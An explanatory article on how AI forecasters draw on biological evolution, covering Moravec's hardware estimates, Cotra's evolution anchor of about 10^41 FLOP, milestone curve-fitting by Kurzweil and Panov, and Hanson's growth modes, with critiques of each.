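# Biological evolution as a basis for quantitative AI forecasts

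## What forecasters take from evolution

Evolution by natural selection is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence. Since the 1970s, people trying to predict when computers will match the human mind have used numbers from evolution, such as how long the stages of animal intelligence took, how much computing nervous systems did, how much information a genome holds, and how far humans are from other apes. The best-known forecast to use such numbers is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of its several starting points is the computation done by all animal nervous systems in history, about 10^41 arithmetic operations. Cotra calls such a starting point a biological anchor, meaning a quantity from biology that serves as a first estimate of the computation needed to build transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world at least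 as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Other forecasters predict "human-level" AI instead. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses that phrase for systems that match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains.

### Natural selection and neural network training

Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass their traits to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those traits. Suppose some crows are slightly better than others at getting insects out of bark, and their chicks inherit part of the difference. If the better foragers raise more chicks, the next generation contains more good foragers, and any new mutation that improves the skill has the same advantage. Over many generations, the small changes add up to organs that nobody designed. Selection depends only on a trait's present effect on reproduction,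 and it doesn't favour intelligence as such. Brains use energy and can delay maturity, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, so a cleverer animal leaves more descendants only where the benefits of cleverness outweigh these drawbacks.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The parameters start at random values, so the first guesses are worthless. After each labelled photograph, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. It usually does this by gradient descent, which calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the measured error. After enough photographs the network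 gives the right answer, though no programmer described what a cat looks like. Forecasters are interested in this process because evolution also produces abilities that nobody specified, through a long run of small changes filtered by results. The resemblance is not exact, because mutations occur without regard to whether they help, while gradient descent calculates the direction of each change first.

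Forecasters measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The total for a training run is the model's training compute. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Japan's K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom cited in 2012 as the most powerful in the world, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would have needed 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to do the same work.

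Numbers like these are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The evolution estimate of 10^41 is about eighteen orders of magnitude (a million million million times) larger than the training compute of GPT-3. An estimate that is off by two orders of magnitude counts as fairly good in this field, though an error that size would ruin most engineering projects.

### The feasibility argument

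Writers used evolution to argue that AI was possible before they used it to forecast when AI would arrive. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) noted that octopuses and vertebrates descend from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net, yet both lines evolved large brains, imaging eyes and rapid learning. If undirected evolution produced intelligence more than once, Moravec reasoned, intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed". He compared the situation with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successful aeroplanes.

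The 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* revises the 1976 argument and adds a general principle: if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. Moravec bases this on his view that evolution and technology are the same kind of search. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines, and both handle complexity by building small assemblies into larger ones. He argues that human culture does this orders of magnitude faster because people can predict the outcome of simple trials and share what they learn. He also softened his forecast from success "in short order" in the 1976 paper to success in a time span like that of other technological accomplishments.

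The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A "defeater" here is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Chalmers supports by pointing out that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought. People have both, so they should be able to create intelligent beings much faster.

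Chalmers considers an opponent who could object that evolution needed nonmechanical help, a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He replies by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that the opponent must openly dispute the first. This answers the appeal to miracles better than the appeal to luck because, as Shulman and Bostrom object, every species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however unlikely that was.

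### Why the argument contains no date

Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. He chose this period because it is conservative but still short enough to be interesting; he did not derive it from evolution. He separately forecasts a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100. The argument itself is compatible with human-level AI in 2030 or in 2300.

Birds proved that flight was possible as well in 1500 as in 1900, but nobody could have used them to predict when the aeroplane would arrive. That depended on better engines. Moravec wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for its weight, and that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He treated processing speed as the equivalent of engine power. In a 1976 paper he estimated that existing computers fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of about a million, and he thought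 that electronics could close the gap in a decade. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made a new estimate and expected cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s. He had also changed the standard from what engineers could build to what an ordinary buyer could afford. Both papers used the same argument for feasibility, and the dates came from the numbers he added to it.

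Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument, only one of which needs an estimate of evolution's computation. The other, the "argument from problem difficulty", is that evolution's success suggests intelligence is not extremely hard to find, so engineers will find it by some method or other. This version instead requires optimism about engineers, which has to be justified on grounds outside biology. If that optimism is strong enough, the argument no longer needs evolution, because sufficiently clever engineers would solve even problems that defeated natural selection.

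The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is more literal. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm is a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. According to the argument, if computers become fast enough, engineers can repeat natural selection's search and should get comparable results. A forecast then requires calculating how much computation the search took and when people will be able to afford that much.

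Since Moravec's paper, calculations of this kind have faced the objection that more computing power may not be enough. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the files of Stanford's AI laboratory, says there is no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that existing computers might already do so if programmed well enough. Chalmers also saw software as the bottleneck in 2010, and therefore distrusted forecasts based on hardware. The objection is now somewhat weaker. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the improvement in AI after 2020 to more computation, and finds that better algorithms have acted much like a multiplier on it. This supports using computation to measure recent progress, but it does not prove that more computation is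 all that is still needed.

### Four quantities

The earliest quantity that forecasters took from evolution is the sequence and pace of its stages. Moravec's 1978 essay includes a tree of life with dates as estimated at the time: the neuron a billion years ago, complex nerve centres at 810 million years, land vertebrates at 490 million, warm-bloodedness at 250 million and tool use at ten million. A forecaster can place current machines on this scale and ask how fast they are moving along it. In a later book chapter, *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that information-handling capacity was growing about ten million times as fast in computers as it had in nervous systems during human evolution. At that rate, a hundred million years of evolution would correspond to ten years of engineering, provided that capacity is what separates one stage from the next.

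A forecaster who uses total computation estimates how many operations a computer would need to imitate all the nervous systems that took part in evolution, rather than how long evolution took. The estimate is in FLOP, the same unit as the training compute of a neural network, so the forecaster can compare it directly with the amount of compute AI developers can buy. This approach assumes that compute is a key bottleneck to progress, an assumption that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, identifies at the start of its guide to Cotra's framework.

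The amount of information in the genome is a much smaller number. Evolution passed down a genome rather than a finished adult brain, and each brain then grew and learned from experience. On this view, what evolution's search produced is no larger than the genome. Cotra's genome anchor accordingly supposes that a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The genome gives only the model's size, so forecasters still have to estimate how much computation it would take to find such a model.

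The last quantity, the size of the change from apes to humans, bears instead on how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. By Moravec's figures, chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains, and gorilla brains about half. Only humans have built a technological civilisation. If a threefold enlargement of an existing design made that difference, a modest enlargement of an AI system might do something similar. But brain size may be the wrong thing to measure. Shulman and Bostrom leave room for difficult innovations somewhere between the cleverest animals and people, which a comparison of brain volumes would miss. Moravec gave much of the credit to culture, suggesting that humans are perhaps not the most individually intelligent animals.

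### Bound, estimate or comparison

Karnofsky treats the computation done by all animals in history as an upper bound, an amount that ought to be enough to develop transformative AI even if engineers find no more efficient method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he gives transformative AI about a two-in-three chance by 2100, partly because Cotra projects that a computation of that size will be affordable by then. He considers the evolution analysis very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

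An upper bound on computation can overcount a good deal and still hold, but leaving something out can invalidate it. Animals evolved in a physical world that nobody had to compute, whereas simulated animals need a simulated world. Shulman and Bostrom note that the computation required becomes utterly infeasible if that world has to be accurate down to its microphysics. They think a purpose-built environment would work better than a copy of nature, which is plausible, but the bound depends on it. Even a sound bound on computation does not by itself set a bound on the date, because somebody has to set up the training, and Karnofsky concedes that giving a system enough tries at the right tasks may prove prohibitively difficult.

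A forecaster who uses the evolutionary figure as a central estimate makes a stronger claim, that the true requirement is probably close to that figure. Defending this claim requires showing that AI development gets about as much out of each operation as natural selection did, or estimating how much more it gets. Shulman and Bostrom tried to find a basis for such an estimate and could not, writing that, for all they knew, the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Given that uncertainty, the evolutionary figure alone is a poor central estimate. Cotra's forecast does not rest on it alone. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes evolution as one of six biological frameworks in her report.

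Loose comparisons between machines and animals require the least evidence, but they are also the least informative. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) drew a "loose parallel" between the two. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved as flexibly as single-celled organisms and that the best robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to bring robots level with reptiles. The parallel is informative as long as machines acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did, but they may not. By Cotra's measure, GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse brain, yet it wrote passable English. Karnofsky suggests that a model that outperforms animals of its own size is a sign that forecasters have overestimated how large a transformative model must be.

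An objection to one claim based on evolution may not apply to another. For example, proof that gradient descent is vastly more efficient than natural selection would rule out 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate but would not weaken it as an upper bound.

### The steps of a forecast

Whichever quantity a forecaster starts from, the work runs in the same order.

1. Choose the quantity, and decide whether it is to serve as a bound, an estimate or a comparison.
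2. Estimate it. Nobody observed the past billion years, so present-day animals, fossils and simplified models of neurons have to stand in for them.
3. Correct it for the differences between natural selection and AI development. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly, which lowers the requirement. If evolution on Earth was unusually lucky, the requirement rises.
4. Convert it to a date. For computation, this means dividing the remaining gap by the rate at which available computation grows. A gap of eighteen orders of magnitude closes in 36 years if computation grows tenfold every two years, and in 18 years if it grows tenfold every year.
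5. Check the result. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods. The separate assumptions are easier to test. Six years after Cotra's report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared her growth rates with the record and traced most of her error to one of them, the speed at which algorithms improve, a figure she had taken from studies of computer science and not from biology.

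## Matching AI progress to the stages and pace of evolution

The history of animals can be used to predict when machines will gain abilities only if machines gain them in roughly the same order as animals did, and if a year of engineering corresponds to a fairly constant number of years of evolution. Moravec assumed both. Later writers fitted curves to lists of milestones or to growth rates. They relied only on pace and stopped comparing particular animals with particular machines.

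### Converting the retina into computing power

To say which animal a computer resembles, Moravec needed one scale for both. He used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. His reference point was the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot programmers had already written software that did a similar job, finding edges and movement in an image. Moravec set out the conversion in 1998:

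1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

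The last step assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. The total comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was estimating how much computing a very efficient program would use to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

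Moravec checked the brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves about as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so nobody could have ruled out a brain estimate a hundred times higher, which would have implied an efficiency of one part in 3,000.

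The journal also published an exchange with readers, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He also compared the two by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's estimate too small, but the arithmetic makes it too large. He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from signals between columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume is the better measure, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than average brain tissue.

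The figures in this exchange differ by a factor of 10,000, and later estimates of the brain's FLOP/s also span several orders of magnitude. Moravec himself had put the brain at only 10 million MIPS in 1991. Because computing power grows exponentially, errors of this size move a forecast relatively little. If power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec found for the late 1990s, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years.

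Hans Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. He expected 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions a second) to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. A top consumer graphics card from the mid-2020s costs roughly $2,000 and performs around 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, though only on highly repetitive work.

### Ten million times faster than evolution

In his 1998 book chapter, Moravec claimed that computers were gaining capacity about ten million times as fast as nervous systems had, but he gave no derivation. He supplied the dates in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), where he compared the number of neurons in large nervous systems since the Cambrian, the period when most major animal groups first appear as fossils, with the number of bits of memory in common large computers.

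| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Wormlike animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | Earliest vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| 100 million or more | Small mammals, 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| Several billion | Early primates, less than 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | Apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |
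| 100 billion | Humans, today | 2005 (expected) |

Animals took 570 million years to cover this range and computers took 65 years, a ratio of about nine million to one, which Moravec rounded to ten million. At that rate, 500 million years of evolution corresponds to 50 years of engineering. Moravec acknowledged that counting one bit as one neuron is arbitrary, but pointed out that a different equivalence would shift the dates without changing the rate.

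The choice of animals makes more difference. Moravec said he was following the biggest nervous systems, yet his entry for 220 million years ago is small mammals, even though by his own account the dinosaurs around them had several billion neurons. If dinosaurs replace the mammals, nervous systems took 350 million years to reach several billion neurons, compared with 55 years for computers, and another 220 million years to reach the human number, compared with ten. The ratio is about six million to one in the first stretch and 22 million to one in the second, which is too unsteady to extrapolate from.

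Memory is also a poor measure of ability. By this table, ordinary computers would have matched the human brain in 2005, but Moravec did not expect humanlike robots until decades later. *Robots, After All* (Moravec 2003) compares behaviour instead. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's appeared perhaps 200 million years later. Moravec judged that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At the same pace, they would match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years, or by about 2038.

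Moravec said that this depends on evolutionary time being a rough measure of engineering difficulty. In 2000 he had supported that idea by supposing that nature ran its experiments at a roughly steady rate, and that a steady engineering effort could do the same.

The engineering side of the ratio depends on how many people are working. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec attributed the ten-million-fold speed to hundreds of thousands of workers making frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. He doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could do enough trial and error to sustain that speed. He also estimated that biological evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. If progress depends on the number of trials, a forecaster should compare the number of trials in engineering and evolution rather than the number of years, which is only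 a proxy.

### McCarthy's objections

Hans Moravec argued that evolution produced a technological civilisation from lifeless matter in only two billion years. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, replied in 1976 with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He answered that evolution apparently spent most of that time on the lower levels of life, perhaps even on single cells that had not yet evolved sex. If so, the total is little help in estimating how hard it is to get from a fish to a person.

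Moravec's later comparisons avoid part of this objection because they begin with the first nervous systems. But a similar doubt applies to the past half-billion years. A hundred million years of little change may mean only that larger brains brought no advantage during that time, and engineers trying to build intelligence would have no reason to pause for a comparable period.

McCarthy also disputed Moravec's use of animals to recommend a method. Moravec thought it significant that nearly all animals have neural nets. McCarthy replied that animal minds had to evolve, and that engineers can use some designs that evolution can't produce. Artificial neural networks later became the leading method in AI, so Moravec's hint was a good one. McCarthy's point still counts against the timetable, since engineers who can use designs unavailable to evolution may also skip its stages.

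McCarthy then disputed Moravec's claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions that slow machines made impractical, calling it "simply false". By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point image, and human vision applied about a thousand such operations. The full job would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and about nine hours on a newer model. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and argued that if he had a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it and show people the result.

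Moravec kept the claim about brute force in his 1978 revision. He also gave a partial answer there, that faster machines let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. At 44 hours an image, a researcher could process about 200 images a year, far too few to tell which method works best. The vision programs that eventually succeeded learned from very large collections of images. They needed both much faster machines and methods that nobody had perfected in 1976. McCarthy had allowed for some of this, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

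The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in 1998. Moravec's evidence that ability follows computing power came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they saw that processor speed was the limit there. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Hanson argued that Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to solve those. Moravec replied that AI's founders had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought robots would have to build up the unconscious foundation in stages, as brains had.

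### The robot generations and their outcome

Moravec expected those stages to arrive as four generations of "universal robots", all-purpose machines that would run different programs for different chores. The first generation, with the mind of a lizard, would do only what its program specified. The second, mouselike generation would choose among alternatives at each step and learn from built-in signals of success and failure. The third, monkeylike generation would rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it, and the fourth, humanlike generation would add abstract reasoning.

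| Robot mind | Dates given in 1991 | MIPS, 2000 paper | MIPS, 2003 paper | Dates given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Perhaps by 2020 |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | 300,000 | About 2033 |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million | 10 million | About 2043 |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million | 300 million | About 2053 |

In the twelve years between the two sets of forecasts, the predicted dates moved about 15 to 18 years later, measured from the middle of each original decade, so the predicted events were further away than before. Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited Moravec's record as a warning about newer forecasts based on biology.

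Moravec's forecast uses animals mainly as names for amounts of computing power, and the gaps of about ten years between generations come from growth in that power rather than from the evolutionary timetable. In the 2003 figures, each generation needs about 30 times the computing power of the one before, which takes five doublings, or ten years if power doubles every two years. Apes with 20 billion neurons appeared 30 million years ago. At ten million years of evolution to one year of engineering, that converts to three years before human level, but Moravec allowed ten years between monkey and human.

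As of October 2026, Moravec's modest predictions have come true, but his prediction of a general-purpose household robot has not. In 2003 he described robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home, recharge themselves and empty their dust at a docking station, and he expected the navigation system they needed to reach consumer prices within ten years. Such vacuum cleaners are now common, and driverless taxis operate in several cities. But he also expected a lizardlike robot by 2020 that could do almost any simple chore. His examples in 1991 included cleaning bathrooms, cooking meals from fresh ingredients, weeding lawns and tuning up cars. Companies have demonstrated general-purpose household robots, but one that reliably does that range of work in an unfamiliar home is still not an ordinary product. Developers have far more than 10,000 MIPS available, so a shortage of the kind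 of computing power Moravec measured is unlikely to be the reason.

Meanwhile, programs without bodies do much of what he expected only from the fourth generation. Language models write working software, prove new theorems and explain their answers in ordinary prose.

Moravec knew that machines had not acquired abilities in the order that evolution produced them. He wrote in 1991 that computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems by 1965, but robots in the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and performed worse than a six-month-old child. By the time he was writing, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but the robotic machinery for moving the pieces was still complex and unreliable. He attributed this difference to how long ago each ability had evolved. Human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions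 of years, and large parts of the brain had become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people were not very good at it.

This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, has predicted the order of AI progress better than his sequence of animals has. It also conflicts with that sequence, because if the most recently evolved abilities are the easiest to build, machines will reach some of the last stages before they finish the first.

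Moravec did expect reasoning programs to keep improving separately and to be combined with robots only in the 2030s. But he thought common sense would have to come from the robots. His example was a medical program that prescribes an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected a robot's internal simulation of the world to provide such a model. Language models avoid such mistakes after training mostly on text. An AI system that reasons better than any monkey but could not tidy a kitchen has no single place on the evolutionary timetable, so a forecaster cannot measure how far it still has to go.

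### Curves fitted to milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a more abstract approach in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He charted major events in the history of the universe, life and technology, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The intervals shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil extended the trend to a "singularity", a period of extraordinarily fast technological change, and dated it to 2045.

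The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list of his own and gave the pattern a formula. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, used 19 events, beginning with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ending with the information revolution of 1950. He fitted them to

t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

where t_n is the date of event number n, T is the length of the whole period, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the last. Because the phases keep shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many of them fit in before the date t*, which Panov called the singularity of the evolution. His best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. The event of 1950 is 54 years before that limit, so the next one should come about 20 years before it, in 1984, followed by others in 1996 and 2001.

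Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, refitted both lists. One of Kurzweil's charts used milestones collected by Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, and Korotayev found that they closely follow

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of major shifts per year in the year t. By this equation the world had about one major shift per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. The curve is a hyperbola, which rises without limit as t approaches 2029. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but an exponential curve has a finite value on every date and so contains no singularity. Korotayev's date for Panov's list is 2027.

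Neither formula includes intelligence or computers. To get an AI forecast from either one, a reader has to assume that the next milestone will be advanced AI and that all the milestones on the list are equally important, so that the arrival of the Middle Ages matters as much as the Cambrian explosion.

Panov cautioned that his formula could not support serious predictions far into the future, and the latest date within his margin of error, 2019, has passed. Korotayev's equation implies a major shift every 14 years in 2000, every five years in 2019 and every 18 months in 2026. Enthusiasts could count some advances in AI among these shifts, but the equation would soon require several events a year on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev does not expect them, and interprets the singularity date as an inflection point after which global development will start to slow.

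World population stopped following such a curve in the mid-1960s, according to *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*. Only a few years earlier, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster had published a hyperbola that fitted it almost perfectly and became infinite around 2027.

Modis rejected the conclusion Kurzweil drew from his milestones. Grinin's *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* traces the long dispute over Kurzweil's singularity, which Modis joined, through papers published from 2006 to 2014. Modis argued that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the first half of one for endless acceleration. In 2002 Modis had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his data and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change was already at about its maximum. The early part of an S-curve can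 fit the same points as an exponential, so the milestones alone could not show whether change was about to accelerate or slow down.

### How choosing the milestones can produce the curve

Panov admitted that no exact method exists for selecting the events. His list looks different when the events are grouped by factors of ten in time before the present.

| Years before the present | Panov's milestones | Number |
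|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | Origin of life; oxygen crisis | 2 |
| 100 million–1 billion | Cambrian explosion; rise of reptiles | 2 |
| 10–100 million | Rise of mammals; spread of apes | 2 |
| 1–10 million | First hominids; first stone tools | 2 |
| 100,000–1 million | Fire; standardised stone tools; Neanderthal culture | 3 |
| 10,000–100,000 | Art and advanced hunting tools; farming | 2 |
| 1,000–10,000 | Cities; Iron Age empires; the Middle Ages | 3 |
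| 100–1,000 | Printing and manufacture; steam and electricity | 2 |
| 10–100 | Information revolution | 1 |

Almost every row has two or three events. This matches the fitted factor of 2.67, because events spaced by that factor occur 2.3 times in each factor of ten. Anyone who picks two or three events for each factor of ten will therefore find a similar α and a singularity close to the date of writing, whether or not history has accelerated, so a scholar who compiled such a list in 1500 would have found the singularity near 1500.

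People may pick events this way because they know more about recent centuries than remote ones and divide the recent past more finely. Korotayev considered a version of this objection based on the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that people judge the size of a stimulus on a roughly logarithmic scale. He accepted that this effect can produce hyperbolic series but concluded that real acceleration explains most of the pattern. He also stressed that Panov and Modis had worked independently and from different sources. That rules out copying, but they could still have shared the same habits of selection.

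Other lists of early events would give a different curve. Panov has two milestones between 4 billion and 1 billion years ago and describes most of that time as free of great shocks. Moravec's 1978 tree of life marks five others in the same span: photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, multicellular life, sexual reproduction and the neuron. With all seven milestones, the average gap is about 500 million years, while Panov's list has a single gap of 2.5 billion. Panov took his periods of human history from I. M. Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history accelerates, so this part of the list is not an independent test of acceleration.

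The charts also make the fit look better than it is. The interval between one event and the next cannot be longer than the time from the first of them to the singularity date, and in a list without huge gaps it will usually be a sizeable fraction of that time. If that fraction varied at random between a fifth and four-fifths, the points would scatter by a factor of four, but on a chart that covers eight or nine factors of ten they would still look like a line.

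Panov could check his curve against one independent date, the start of the chemical evolution that led to life. Extended backwards, the curve implies that this process took 5 to 7 billion years, but on Earth it took less than 0.2 billion. He kept the curve and proposed that the chemistry had begun on older planets and reached Earth through space. He may be right, but the mismatch could also be evidence against the curve.

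Few people would deny that change is faster now than in the Stone Age. The exact rates and dates that milestone lists add to this observation come largely from the compilers' choices.

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth rates depend less on anyone's choice of events. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, studied world product, the total value of what people produce, over two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, describe it well. Growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. He treated the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier period of the same kind.

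Hanson estimated that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the output of hunters about every 224,000 years, and the output of farmers about every 900 years. World product has doubled about every 15 years over the past century, but Hanson argued in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the move from farming to industry is unfinished and that the doubling time is falling towards six years.

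With six years as the final figure, the economy grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster in each period than in the one before. Another step of that size would make the world economy double every nine to fifteen days. Hanson estimated when this might happen from the total growth in each period. World product rose by a factor of a few hundred each time, or eight or nine doublings, which industry would complete in about 130 years at the present rate or about 50 if output doubled every six years. He wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode might appear within the next century. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he suggested that the change would take less than five years and that the economy would then double every month or faster.

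The calculation does not identify which technology would cause the next transition. AI is a natural candidate because an economy that needs human workers could hardly double in two weeks when people take two decades to grow up, but that argument does not come from the growth data. Hanson's forecast depends on the next transition resembling the earlier ones in size and timing, not on machines passing through the stages of animal evolution, as Moravec's does.

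Only two of these three transitions, to farming and to industry, fall within the record of world product. The earliest connects brain size with economic output, which have no common unit, so it is included mainly because its growth ratio is similar to the other two. Even if the three ratios were independent draws from one distribution, a fourth would have an even chance of falling outside their range. The uncertainty is larger than that, because nobody knows whether the ratios share a distribution or whether there will be a fourth transition.

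The data are also weak. Hanson called the figures for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Open Philanthropy, in a later study of long-run growth, credits him as the first to study economic output over so long a span and notes that he relied mainly on numbers from the economist Brad De Long. For the distant past, those numbers depend on population estimates because nobody recorded output. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a writer who had modelled the same evidence doubted that sophisticated mathematics adds much when the data are so bad. He also warned that almost any curve will "fit" if the modeller does not specify what kinds of error to expect.

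Researchers have fitted both hyperbolas and sequences of exponentials to long-run growth. With a hyperbola, growth accelerates continuously towards a particular date, whereas with Hanson's exponentials it can stay steady for a long time and then jump, at a date that is only loosely constrained. The historical record is too coarse to decide between the two models, but it gives fairly good evidence that growth became far faster after farming began and again after industry did. A forecaster who assumes that this can never happen a third time therefore needs a reason besides the past century of steady growth.

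## Estimating how much computation evolution used

The hard part of estimating evolution's computation is deciding what to count. Ajeya Cotra counted the activity of nervous systems. Others have added bodies, surroundings or every atom in them, or have started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their totals run from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP. A forecaster who uses such an estimate does not have to assume that machines will acquire abilities in the same order as animals did, or that history is accelerating towards a particular date.

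Much of the spread in these estimates arises because some measure how much information processing animals did, while others measure how much computation it would take to simulate the animals and their world. The simulation can take many orders of magnitude more, because a computer has to calculate physical events, such as the fall of a stone, that happen in nature without any calculation.

### Cotra's calculation

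Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on in animals at any one moment:

1. The first neurons appeared about 6×10^8 years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 animals were alive at any moment.
3. Each performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, so together they performed 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.
4. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

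Only the 10^41 in step 4 is comparable with the training compute of an AI model, because the 10^25 in step 3 is a rate rather than a total. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, the world's animals perform that much computation in about two seconds.

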